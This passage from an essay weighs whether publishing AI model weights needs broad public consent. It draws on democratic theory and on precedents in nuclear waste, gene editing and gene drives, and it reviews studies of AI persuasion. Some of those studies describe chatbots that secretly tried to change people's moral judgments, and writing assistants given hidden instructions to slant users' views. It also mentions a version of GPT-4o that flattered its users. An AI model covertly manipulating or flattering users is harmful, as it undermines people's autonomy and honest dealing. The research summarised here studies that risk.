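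The threshold therefore has to depend on how irreversible a decision is. Under Andrae's test, a decision is irreversible if the cost of reversing it would deter a whole society from an alternative it preferred. This excludes many decisions that are merely expensive to reverse. But people will disagree about how to apply the test, and each side will be tempted to describe the other's plans as irreversible. Somebody would have to settle that dispute first, presumably by a vote that needs its own threshold.

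People who are not yet born cannot agree to anything, whatever the voting threshold. If every living adult voted to leave nuclear waste to the next century, the vote would impose no external costs by Buchanan and Tullock's measure, because that measure leaves out the people who will have to guard the waste. In a later essay that Andrae quotes, Offe observes that we can expect to meet our great-grandchildren at most, and that nobody born after them will be able to reproach us. A large majority can even make matters worse for later generations by using its strength to bind them. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 declared that its bill of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever". That may protect later citizens from an abusive government, but it also limits what they can choose.

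Bangert's remedy is for people who design technical systems to make it a central aim that others can later revise the systems or compensate for their effects. He thinks nobody needs a majority's permission to pursue this aim, and he would prohibit an option outright only to avoid particularly large risks. He also rejects the idea, which the philosopher Hans Jonas considered in 1979, that a well-informed and benevolent tyrant might protect the future better than a majority would. He thinks such a ruler would face the same uncertainty as everyone else and could make far worse mistakes.

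The objection about unborn people is less serious for a published model than for nuclear waste. Scientists' use of a model now peaks within a year or two of its release, and even a model that lasts ten years in commercial products will mostly affect people who are alive today. A developer or a government could ask those people, or their parents if they are children. The objection would become serious again if successive models passed on the same values for decades.

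The objection that most directly affects premise 5, the claim that a developer must put something in the place of lost reversibility, is that a supermajority does not restore the losers' ability to reopen the decision. It may leave fewer losers, but a group that makes up a tenth of the voters can be outvoted under a two-thirds rule just as it can under a simple majority. Voting also ignores how much people care. Pasquino contrasts it with acclamation, where a hundred passionate people can drown out two hundred lukewarm ones. If a model misstates the history of a small people, they may care far more about the error than the millions who voted for the model's release without thinking of them.

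Pasquino accepts that majorities set taxes and foreign policy, but thinks majority rule would be a suicide pact if they could also determine a person's religious, moral and sexual preferences. This is why, he argues, constitutions put some choices beyond the reach of a simple majority. His argument suggests that for some disputes about models, such as how they should talk about euthanasia, no majority would be large enough to justify imposing one answer. People might more reasonably agree that a model should present the question as contested. That is also a value choice, and someone who thinks euthanasia is plainly wrong, or plainly a right, will object to it.

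### Is publishing a model a political decision?

No vote takes place when a company publishes a model's weights, so there is no defeated minority in the usual sense. Sartori's account still helps because he defines politics by what a decision does to people. He calls a decision "collectivized" if it applies to a whole community and somebody enforces it on that community, whether one person made it or everyone did. Companies also make such decisions when they impose choices on their workers and customers, which Sartori calls economic power.

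Political decisions differ from economic ones in three ways. They are sovereign, meaning they can overrule any other rule. People cannot opt out of them, because they apply throughout the community. And they are sanctionable, meaning the state can enforce them through its monopoly of legal force.

A published model clearly fails two of these tests. Its values are not sovereign, because they override no law, and a court can order a company to ignore its chatbot's recommendations. No law punishes people for disagreeing with a model either. A model may refuse a request, but the user is still free to do the thing another way. Whether people can exit depends on how they come to deal with the model.

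The answer changes when a government uses a model. Suppose a benefits office installs an open-weight model to assess claims, and the model tends to treat unmarried couples as less deserving. The office's decisions have the force of law, and a claimant cannot take her claim to another office. This case meets all three of Sartori's tests. But the political decision here is the office's choice to use the model, which it can reverse by installing a different one.

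An irreversible model release binds nobody by itself. The later decisions that do bind people, by governments, landlords and employers, are usually reversible. This is a serious difficulty for the argument that developers need wider agreement before such a release, because the democratic theory behind it was designed for decisions that are both binding and irreversible, like a parliament's vote to build a nuclear power station. The theory would apply more fully if so many institutions came to depend on the model that they could not realistically switch.

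A vote on publication would also need a group of voters. Urfalino argues that a majority can bind a minority only within a body whose members see it as a single whole. A model's users don't form such a body. They live in many countries and mostly know nothing of one another, and people the model affects may not use it at all. If 70 per cent of a model's American users approved its values, a dissatisfied user in Kenya would have no reason to feel bound by the result. A parliament could vote for its own citizens, who might accept the outcome, but publication would impose the result on everyone else.

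A developer might justify its choices without claiming to represent people. Zürn (2013), in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“*, points out that Germany's constitutional court does not claim to represent different parts of the population. Its judges appeal to the constitution and to their expertise, and for decades the public has had high trust in the court while trust in parliament has declined. Zürn takes this as evidence that people accept the court's justification, and he connects it to a wider trend that he calls the decreasing dignity of majority decisions.

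AI companies could appeal to expertise in the same way, and they would have a good case on questions such as whether a model gives accurate medical advice. But the German court interprets a constitution, and the public can check its reasoning against that text. A company that writes its own principles and then interprets them has no comparable authority, and its engineers have no special expertise on whether euthanasia is wrong.

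### Exit from open and hosted models

Sartori credits the idea of exit to the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted leaving an organisation with staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit is usually a matter of how hard it is to leave. Pasquino remarks that emigrants know how expensive it is to leave a country, and that Athenians who had voted against the expedition to Syracuse still had to board the ships.

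People who run an open-weight model themselves can usually switch to a different one easily, even if they cannot afford to retrain a very large model.

Users can also leave a hosted model easily when several similar services compete. Leaving is much harder if one service dominates, for example because schools assign it, employers require it and other software connects only to it. A user who dislikes its values then has to give up the schoolwork or the job. She also cannot keep the old version if the provider changes it, as users who protested the removal of GPT-4o found. By Sartori's test, such a service is closer to political power than a published model is, even though its provider can revise it overnight.

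Whether people can leave a model and whether a decision about it can be reversed are separate questions, and they can favour different kinds of model. Leaving protects the individuals who are able to do so, while reversing a decision protects everyone at once, but only if somebody can persuade or compel the provider to act. A dominant hosted service with no effective regulator would give its users neither an easy way to leave nor an effective say in what it does.

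People who live with someone else's choice of model, such as the housing association's tenants, cannot opt out of either kind. Requiring the developer to seek wider agreement before publishing would give them some influence over the model's starting values. They could influence the decision that actually affects them if whoever chose the model had to consult them or let them appeal to a person.

### Revoking consent after deployment

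Public input before release is limited because people are asked about a model they have not yet used. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, regard the period after deployment as missing from discussions of "democratic" AI. They propose a system in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI product, and an administrator looks for patterns in the reports and acts when one matches an agreed trigger.

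Dai and colleagues open with the example of the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance, and learned of it because so many users complained on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that this worked because the problem was widespread and easy to joke about. Complaints about a fault that affected only a small group, or that made for a dull post, might never have spread. They know of no public reporting system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI.

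The proposal is about evaluation, but it leads to a stronger demand. If public input is supposed to make a model legitimate, and people learn what they agreed to only by living with it, then they should be able to withdraw their consent afterwards. This is another form of premise 2, in which people who have agreed to a model can accept the risk because they can change their minds.

A developer cannot honour that demand once it has published the weights. Read strictly, the demand would make publishing weights illegitimate even with everyone's agreement, which seems too strong. People often agree to things they cannot take back, such as having a tattoo or selling a house, and we don't usually think their consent is worthless. We do expect them to know that the step is final. A developer that consults the public about a release should therefore at least tell people that they won't be able to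 take back their agreement, and shouldn't count their approval of a hosted trial as approval of publication.

The power to revoke consent can also pass to the organisations that use the model. In Dai and colleagues' examples, the developer, a customer or an outside body may collect reports about a system. A hospital collects clinicians' reports about a tool that writes up appointments, and a non-profit organisation collects complaints about a bank's lending algorithm as evidence for a possible discrimination case. Neither needs the developer's cooperation to act on what it learns. If a hospital ran an open-weight model, it could replace the model in response to patients' reports, and the patients would in effect have revoked their consent to its use there. Other hospitals could go on using it.

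VAERS is an existing system through which Americans report suspected side effects of vaccines. Nobody can withdraw a dose that a patient has already received, but the reports can prompt further research and warnings to others. Reports about a published model could do something similar. They would be harder to collect than reports about ChatGPT, because each report has to concern an identifiable system. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient slanted advice, the cause might be the original weights, somebody's retraining or the clinic's own instructions, and the patient cannot tell which.

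Providers can revoke hosted models, but the public could compel them to do so only if a law or contract specified how many reports, or whose vote, would require it. People who were happy with the model would then lose. If the provider kept the old version available, it could let them try to win it back later, which would give them the reason to accept defeat that Manin described.

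## What have other fields required before irreversible steps?

Environmental law has long treated irreversible damage as a special case. In 1992, governments agreed on the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a non-binding set of principles. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

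Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle does not require anyone to prove that a project is safe or to obtain the public's agreement. It also covers serious harm that people can undo.

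Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers weak versions like Rio's sensible. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he criticizes the stronger kind, which would forbid any step that might cause harm until somebody showed it to be safe. Regulation can also cause harm, for instance by keeping a useful drug off the market, so a strong principle taken literally would forbid both acting and failing to act. A rule that no developer may publish weights until it has ruled out every harm would have the same fault, because withholding weights can also harm people. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* objects that critics of precaution talk as though every choice carried equal risks on both sides. It argues that saving energy instead of drilling for oil at sea avoids a catastrophic risk and adds no appreciable one.

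In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein also proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. The principle turns the economists' option value into an instruction for regulators, but it does not specify how large the premium should be or who may decide to pay it.

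Any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, so the word "irreversible" needs a definition. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something distinctive or even unique, which he discusses again in *Irreversibility* (2010). The extinction of a species is irreversible in both senses. Publishing weights gives up flexibility but destroys nothing unique by itself, so Sunstein's principle supports caution about a release mainly where regulators expect to learn something by waiting.

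People in three other fields have had to decide what to demand before a particular irreversible step, and they chose different answers.

### French law on nuclear waste

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste deep underground near the village of Bure. An act of 28 June 2006 instructed Andra, the national agency for radioactive waste, to design a reversible repository and left the conditions to a later act (Assemblée nationale 2016). The government first included an article on the repository, called Cigéo, in a bill on economic growth. The Constitutional Council struck out the article in August 2015 because parliament had adopted it by an unconstitutional procedure. Parliament then passed a separate act on 25 July 2016.

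The committee text of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. This covers more than being able to dig the waste up again.

The procedure gives them several occasions to do so. Andra may at first run only a pilot phase. It then reports on the results, and a scientific commission, the nuclear safety authority and local councils give their opinions. The government puts a bill to parliament that adapts the conditions of reversibility, and only then can the safety authority license full operation. The authority must refuse if the repository does not guarantee reversibility. Under the text the Assemblée nationale (2016) debated that July, the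 licence to create the repository must also set a minimum period of reversibility, "à titre de précaution" (as a precaution), of at least 100 years. The safety authority, ASN (2016), noted in its opinion on the bill that this minimum predated the 2016 act. Permanent closure requires a separate act of parliament.

None of these stages requires more than an ordinary majority in parliament, although France also held national public debates on the waste in 2005 and on Cigéo in 2013. The law instead demands more of the engineers, who must leave later parliaments choices about the project. This answers Offe's worry about nuclear power more directly than a larger majority would, because opponents who lose one vote still have a real chance of winning a later one.

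Environmental associations led by Meuse nature environnement challenged France's law on storing radioactive waste, which led to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023). *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution* (Marolleau, 2023) explains that the Conseil accepted that legislators must see that choices made for present needs do not compromise later generations' ability to meet theirs. It nevertheless upheld the law.

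Critics doubt that the reversibility is real. Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, a campaign site's extract from a parliamentary inquiry, reports the inquiry's view that reversibility seems possible only in the first decades of operation. The association France Nature Environnement told the inquiry that recovering the waste packages was technically unthinkable. The law also provides for regular reviews of reversibility. Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), from the association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, explains that Andra had promised a consultation to define the reviews' role, their outputs and how they would feed into decisions, but these points were still open nearly ten years after the act.

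Even if everything works, a century is only 1 per cent of the ten thousand years for which Andrae expects societies to store nuclear waste. Reversibility also requires somebody to maintain and guard the open galleries. The French approach postpones the irreversible step so that people who know more can take it, but they still have to take it.

### The consensus condition on heritable gene editing

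Heritable gene editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers of the first international summit on the subject wrote that existing regulators could judge edits to other cells, because those affect only the patient. Heritable changes, they wrote, would be difficult to remove from the population and would not stay within one community or country. They considered any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

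In the closest precedent to the argument about published weights, a committee reviewing a single technology asked for wider agreement on uses whose results would spread and last. Later committees dropped that condition from their requirements for clinical use.

| Year | Source | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First summit | Safety and efficacy, broad societal consensus, regulatory oversight |
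| 2017 | US National Academies' report | Compelling reasons, no reasonable alternative, strict oversight |
| 2018 | Second summit | Lower risks, independent oversight, compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up, attention to societal effects |
| 2023 | Third summit | Reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval, rigorous oversight |

The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had signed the 2015 statement, was surprised and protested in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that two of the academies behind the summit had taken only 14 months to conclude that clinical trials should go ahead under strict conditions. The 2015 summit had left open whether anyone should use heritable editing at all. In her reading, the academies' new report treated its use against disease as settled, and they asked the public only about enhancement, such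 as improving athletic ability. She suspected that they had found consensus too daunting to pursue.

She also admitted that the condition was vague. She asked of broad societal consensus, "How would we know it if we saw it?" She had no complete answer, but thought the customs of particular communities might help. In one account she cites, the Navajo discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Quakers can act together even if some members do not fully agree. A women's peace camp held that it had reached consensus when no member felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing. All three tests depend on what dissenters think after a discussion, and none requires a set percentage of support. But they come from groups whose members can meet, and it is hard to see who would check what dissenters think across a whole society.

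Others doubted that consensus was possible. Chapman, a medical ethicist then at New York University, pointed out that people who think an embryo has the moral status of a person will object to destroying those that doctors do not select. She expected disagreement even among supporters about which diseases were serious enough. She still wanted the public to take part. *Human genome editing* (2020), a paper on preventing rogue actors, also supports public participation and argues that a failure to agree on everything should not derail the process. On that view, people should have the opportunity to be heard. This is a much weaker requirement than the 2015 condition, under which continued disagreement would have stopped clinical use.

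In November 2018, as the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing met in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. In the *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018), the organisers called his work irresponsible but proposed a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions. Many critics accused He of violating an international consensus, and in *Human Genome Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology), Baylis asked which consensus they meant.

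*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018) reports the German Ethics Council's account of how opinion on heritable editing changed. The earlier view was that editing was impermissible as long as its risks were undetermined, and the later view was that it was permissible if they were accurately determined. Under the later view, safety is enough to make editing permissible. In September 2020 an international commission set out a pathway for approving limited uses and left the social and ethical questions largely to others. Commentators called that division artificial. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Heritable human genome editing* accepts the criticism but sees some progress in admitting that such questions need more than a couple of chapters at the end of a scientific report.

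The *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (Royal Society, 2023) still judged heritable human genome editing unacceptable. The organisers noted that societal discussion had not concluded, but they no longer listed consensus among the minimum conditions.

Researchers in the Netherlands held 27 public dialogues on human germline gene editing between 2019 and 2021 and began a second series in 2022. In *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024) want participants to "agree and disagree more precisely", with elected politicians making the decisions. A parliament can learn from such dialogues what people value and why, but the dialogues cannot show that society has consented.

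The missing condition, society's agreement, may soon matter more. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that two studies edited human embryos with unprecedented precision, although scientists warned of significant obstacles to doing so safely. She counts 70 countries whose laws reflect the view that the practice is too dangerous. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the head of Origin Genomics, a New York company, argues that it may be time to reconsider the American ban. If such companies solve the safety problems, they would still have needed society's agreement under the 2015 statement, whereas the later conditions leave that question to each country's legislators.

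### Gene drives and the halt in Burkina Faso

A gene drive is a genetic modification that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, whereas about half inherit an ordinary gene carried on one of a pair of chromosomes. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024.

In a simplified population where the gene drive always copies itself and does not harm its carriers, the share of chromosomes without it is squared each generation. If 1 per cent of the mosquitoes' chromosomes carry the drive at first, the share without it falls from 0.99 to 0.99², or about 0.98, and then to about 0.96. After nine generations it is 0.99^512, which is less than 0.01, so more than 99 per cent of chromosomes carry the drive. An ordinary harmless gene released in the same numbers would stay at around 1 per cent.

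In its 2016 report *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a committee of the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing organisms modified with gene drives into the environment. It thought the potential benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. It recommended testing in phases, from the laboratory to a staged release with monitoring afterwards, and urged researchers to involve the public and affected communities.

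Testing in phases works only if the early phases stay small, and a gene drive like the one in the example would not. Geneticists call it self-sustaining because a small release can keep spreading on its own. A self-limiting drive spreads for a while and then dies out. One version, the daisy chain, splits the drive into parts, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears. The second part then loses its help and disappears too, and so on until the whole drive stops. A trial of a self-limiting drive can fail without committing everyone to the result, though the modified animals may already have affected their surroundings.

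In November 2018, the governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on protecting nature, added the question of consent. Their *Synthetic biology* decision called for a precautionary approach and set three conditions for considering any release, even an experimental one. Scientists must have assessed the risks case by case, measures to manage the risks must be in place, and the consent, or the approval and involvement, of potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities must have been "sought or obtained".

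The third condition applies only "where appropriate" and where applicable under national circumstances and legislation. The words "sought or obtained" leave room for a government to ask, hear a refusal and go ahead. This wording let both sides claim success. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that campaigners who had failed to get a moratorium still hailed the decision as a landmark. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), which supports the technology, reads the same decision as "cautious but supportive". Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that governments were still arguing about synthetic biology when the treaty's scientific advisers met there in summer 2026.

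Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives in Africa, has proceeded in small steps. In Burkina Faso it first released sterile modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive, in 2019. In 2025 it released another strain without a gene drive, altered to father almost only males, which do not transmit malaria. By its own account (Target Malaria, 2025), the national biosafety agency authorised a release on 11 July 2025, the environmental agency approved it four days later, and a health ethics committee and the villages at the field sites also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reported in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*.

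A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project nationwide. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that officials had sealed the buildings holding modified mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples. The government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. A coalition of local critics had opposed the release, and one of its representatives, Ali Tapsoba, wants a moratorium because he fears unpredictable environmental effects.

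The cautious approach worked in one respect. Because the released mosquitoes had no gene drive, the government could stop the project a week later and expect the modification to fade. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, sealing a laboratory would have done very little to stop the modification from spreading.

Target Malaria's record on obtaining consent is less encouraging. As early as 2018, GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, claimed that people in the target villages had neither been consulted nor given consent, contrary to what the project said. By 2025 Target Malaria had permits from the relevant agencies and the villages' agreement, but the ministry could still end the work on its own authority. Villagers who had wanted the project had no vote on ending it. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control centre, thinks countries should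 assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. But a self-sustaining gene drive could cross borders with the mosquitoes, and one country's decision would then impose it on its neighbours.

### How the three responses would apply to weights

French legislators built reversibility into the project, the 2015 summit asked for wider agreement, and gene-drive researchers have tried to proceed in small steps. Each approach has an inexact equivalent for AI models.

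Building in reversibility would mean keeping the model hosted, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The provider could commit to reviews at fixed dates, where outsiders could press for changes to the model's values. Publishing the weights would then be a separate, final decision that needs its own authority, like the permanent closure of a repository. A developer that intends to publish anyway can provide a weaker form of reversibility by making the model easy to replace in the products built on it. This would not recover any copies, but it would reduce dependence on the model's contested values. Given the doubts about Cigéo, somebody should try replacing the model in a working clinic, since a reversal that exists only in the documentation may turn out to be impossible.

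Seeking wider agreement is harder to apply to AI models. The 2015 condition covered a "proposed application", such as preventing one inherited disease, but a general-purpose model has thousands of applications, most of which its publisher does not know. A developer could instead ask about particular value choices, such as whether the model should present euthanasia as a contested question. It would have to specify in advance whom it will ask and what result would count as a refusal. If it does not define a refusal, it can declare the condition met or quietly abandon it.

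The biodiversity convention's focus on affected communities is more promising for some models. If a company trained a model on the texts of a small indigenous people, it could identify that people and ask for their consent before releasing it. The wording would have to be stricter than "sought or obtained" for their refusal to be binding.

Small steps help a developer only if it can stop after each one, as it can with a hosted trial. Sharing weights with approved researchers looks like a confined field trial, but after LLaMA leaked, the restricted release became practically a general one. Published weights don't resemble either type of gene drive very closely. Copies do not die out after a few generations as a self-limiting drive does, although people may stop using them. They also spread only when somebody chooses the model for a new use, so a clinic can decline a model that other clinics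 use, even if its patients cannot. A village has no such choice about a self-sustaining drive that its neighbours have released.

### Where the comparison fails

In all three fields, the irreversible step starts from a known place and usually needs permission. Andra cannot open its repository without a licence, and Burkina Faso could send officials to a particular building. A fertility clinic that offered edited embryos in the United States would be breaking the law. But publishing a model's weights usually requires no licence, and a developer can do it from almost anywhere. If one country refused permission, a company in another could publish a similar model worldwide the same day. Edited genes and mosquitoes also cross borders, but they take generations to spread, which gives governments some time to respond.

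The harms differ as well. Radiation leaks, unintended mutations and malaria cases are physical, and people who disagree about policy can often agree on how to measure them. A safety authority can therefore judge whether a nuclear waste repository meets its standard, but no comparable authority exists to judge whether a model has the right view of unmarried couples, and a longer trial would not change that.

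Heritable gene editing is a partial exception, because much of the dispute is about the status of embryos and the kind of society people want. The committees that considered it kept the conditions about safety and dropped the one about public agreement. This is only one case, but a developer that adopted a list of conditions for publishing weights would also be tempted to drop public agreement. It could use test results to show that it had met the safety conditions, but nobody would have the authority to declare that the public had agreed.

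## Does every deployment change people's values irreversibly anyway?

The rules on nuclear waste, gene editing and gene drives each set stricter requirements for an irreversible step. Someone could doubt that AI has such a distinct step. A hosted chatbot may talk to millions of people about euthanasia, Taiwan or how to bring up children, and some of them will change their opinions. When the provider changes the model, those people keep their new opinions, vote based on them and pass them on. A social media company's rules can have similar effects by changing what its users see.

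One objection is that every widely used AI system changes people's values irreversibly, so a developer needs no more legitimacy to publish a model's weights than a provider needs to update a model. Objectors can accept that nobody can recall published weights. They argue that critics of open release care about what happens to people, and that a provider cannot undo its system's influence on people's opinions either.

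The objection holds only if a model's effects on people's values last. If people's opinions drift back soon after they stop using a model, a provider can reverse those effects by withdrawing it, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy researcher David Collingridge explained why societies so often regret technologies they could once have changed. A technology's effects are hard to predict until many people are using it. By then they have built other things around it, and changing it has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". American cities, for example, grew up around the car, so a city that now wants fewer cars has to alter its streets, shops and suburbs as well.

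Collingridge advised decision makers to prefer technologies that stay correctable, so that mistakes come to light early and are easy to fix. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice resembles the economists' advice to keep options open, but it requires less knowledge. The worked example of hosting before release assumed a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome, whereas Collingridge was concerned with decisions for which nobody can give such a number or even list the possible outcomes.

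His dilemma applies to hosted models too. A provider can change its model on any day, but this becomes harder as schools, clinics and other software come to depend on it. Users may also object, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of the copies on the day of release, when it knows least about their effects. Hosting postpones this loss of control but does not always prevent it. Its advantage is real, but smaller than the contrast between "reversible" and "irreversible" suggests.

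### Technologies that change how people judge them

Collingridge's account assumes that people who discover a technology's bad effects will recognise them as bad, but the technology may have changed their idea of what is bad. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and screen. They traced how people found new meanings for privacy while arguing about the device, a process they call "morality in the making". They hope that studying such arguments as a technology arrives will help anticipate moral change in a modest, evidence-based way. Kudina's *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* is a book about how technologies and values influence each other.

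If a model can change its users' values, a hosted trial is a less reliable way to learn about the model's own values. Suppose that after two years 80 per cent of users approve of how a model discusses assisted dying. The model may have been fair from the start, or two years of conversations may have shifted users' views towards the model's. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so the developer would have to record people's views before the trial or ask people who had never used the model.

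Democratic theory has a similar difficulty. People on the losing side of a decision can accept it because they may reopen it later, but they won't try to if living with it has changed their minds. Such a change isn't necessarily bad, since people also improve their values by hearing new arguments. The Google Glass study shows people revising a value in response to a technology, but it doesn't establish that the new meanings of privacy lasted. Supporting the objection would take evidence that people could not revise the value back.

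### What happens to opinions during a conversation

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group wrote unaided, and the other two had a writing assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for three quarters of a second. One of these groups got suggestions arguing that social media was good, and the other got suggestions arguing that it was bad.

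Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one view were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" because a model may favour one view by accident and its users may not notice.

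The researchers surveyed people in the same session, so the experiment measured only an immediate effect. They also deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided to find out what was possible. They used hidden instructions after finding that retraining the model did not consistently produce the intended opinion. The slant therefore came from the people running the assistant, not from the model's weights, and an employer could give the same instructions to an open-weight or hosted model.

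In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, and writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggested words, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Mor Naaman, who worked on this study and the earlier one, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not help. These experiments also measured attitudes just after the task.

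### What is left weeks or months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up. People rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, then held a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The humans included champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the AI systems were more persuasive than any of the human groups. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants repeated their ratings. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 per cent of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

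Other studies covered shorter periods, and the share of the effect that lasted varied. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on people's political opinions remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but only about 21 per cent of that effect remained after a week. The effect lasted best among the most extreme partisans.

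*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the exception. In Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned, it was 6.8. When the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose and stayed higher. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the offender were inconsistent.

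That is the best evidence for lasting change in moral judgments, but it is weak. The sample was small and young, and the result on strictness came from only 26 people. The design is also a problem, because the chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody talks to them. Ratings in the comparison condition averaged close to the midpoint, so they would not reveal this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled it out, but a larger study that assigned the direction at random would be more convincing.

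| Study | What changed | Last measurement | How much was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Views on social media | Same session | Not measured later |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Views on societal issues | Just after the task | Not measured later |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | One week | About 21 per cent |
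| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings | About two weeks | All of it |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | One month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on policy | Five to ten months | About 14 per cent |

The studies used different models, topics and measures, so their percentages are not points on a single curve. In all but one of the studies that followed up with participants, most of the effect had disappeared by the last measurement.

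A small remainder could still matter because people talk to chatbots repeatedly. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone's opinion by one point. If 79 per cent of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total never exceeds about 1.3 points and disappears within weeks of the last conversation. If 14 per cent of each shift never fades, that permanent part alone reaches about 7 points after a year. The objection is strong only under the second pattern. Both patterns are consistent with some of the results above, and only studies that follow regular users for much longer could distinguish them.

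A temporary change of opinion can also have permanent consequences if people act on it before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) similarly reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. An effect that lasts only a week could change an election if it comes in the week of the vote.

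### Spoken language

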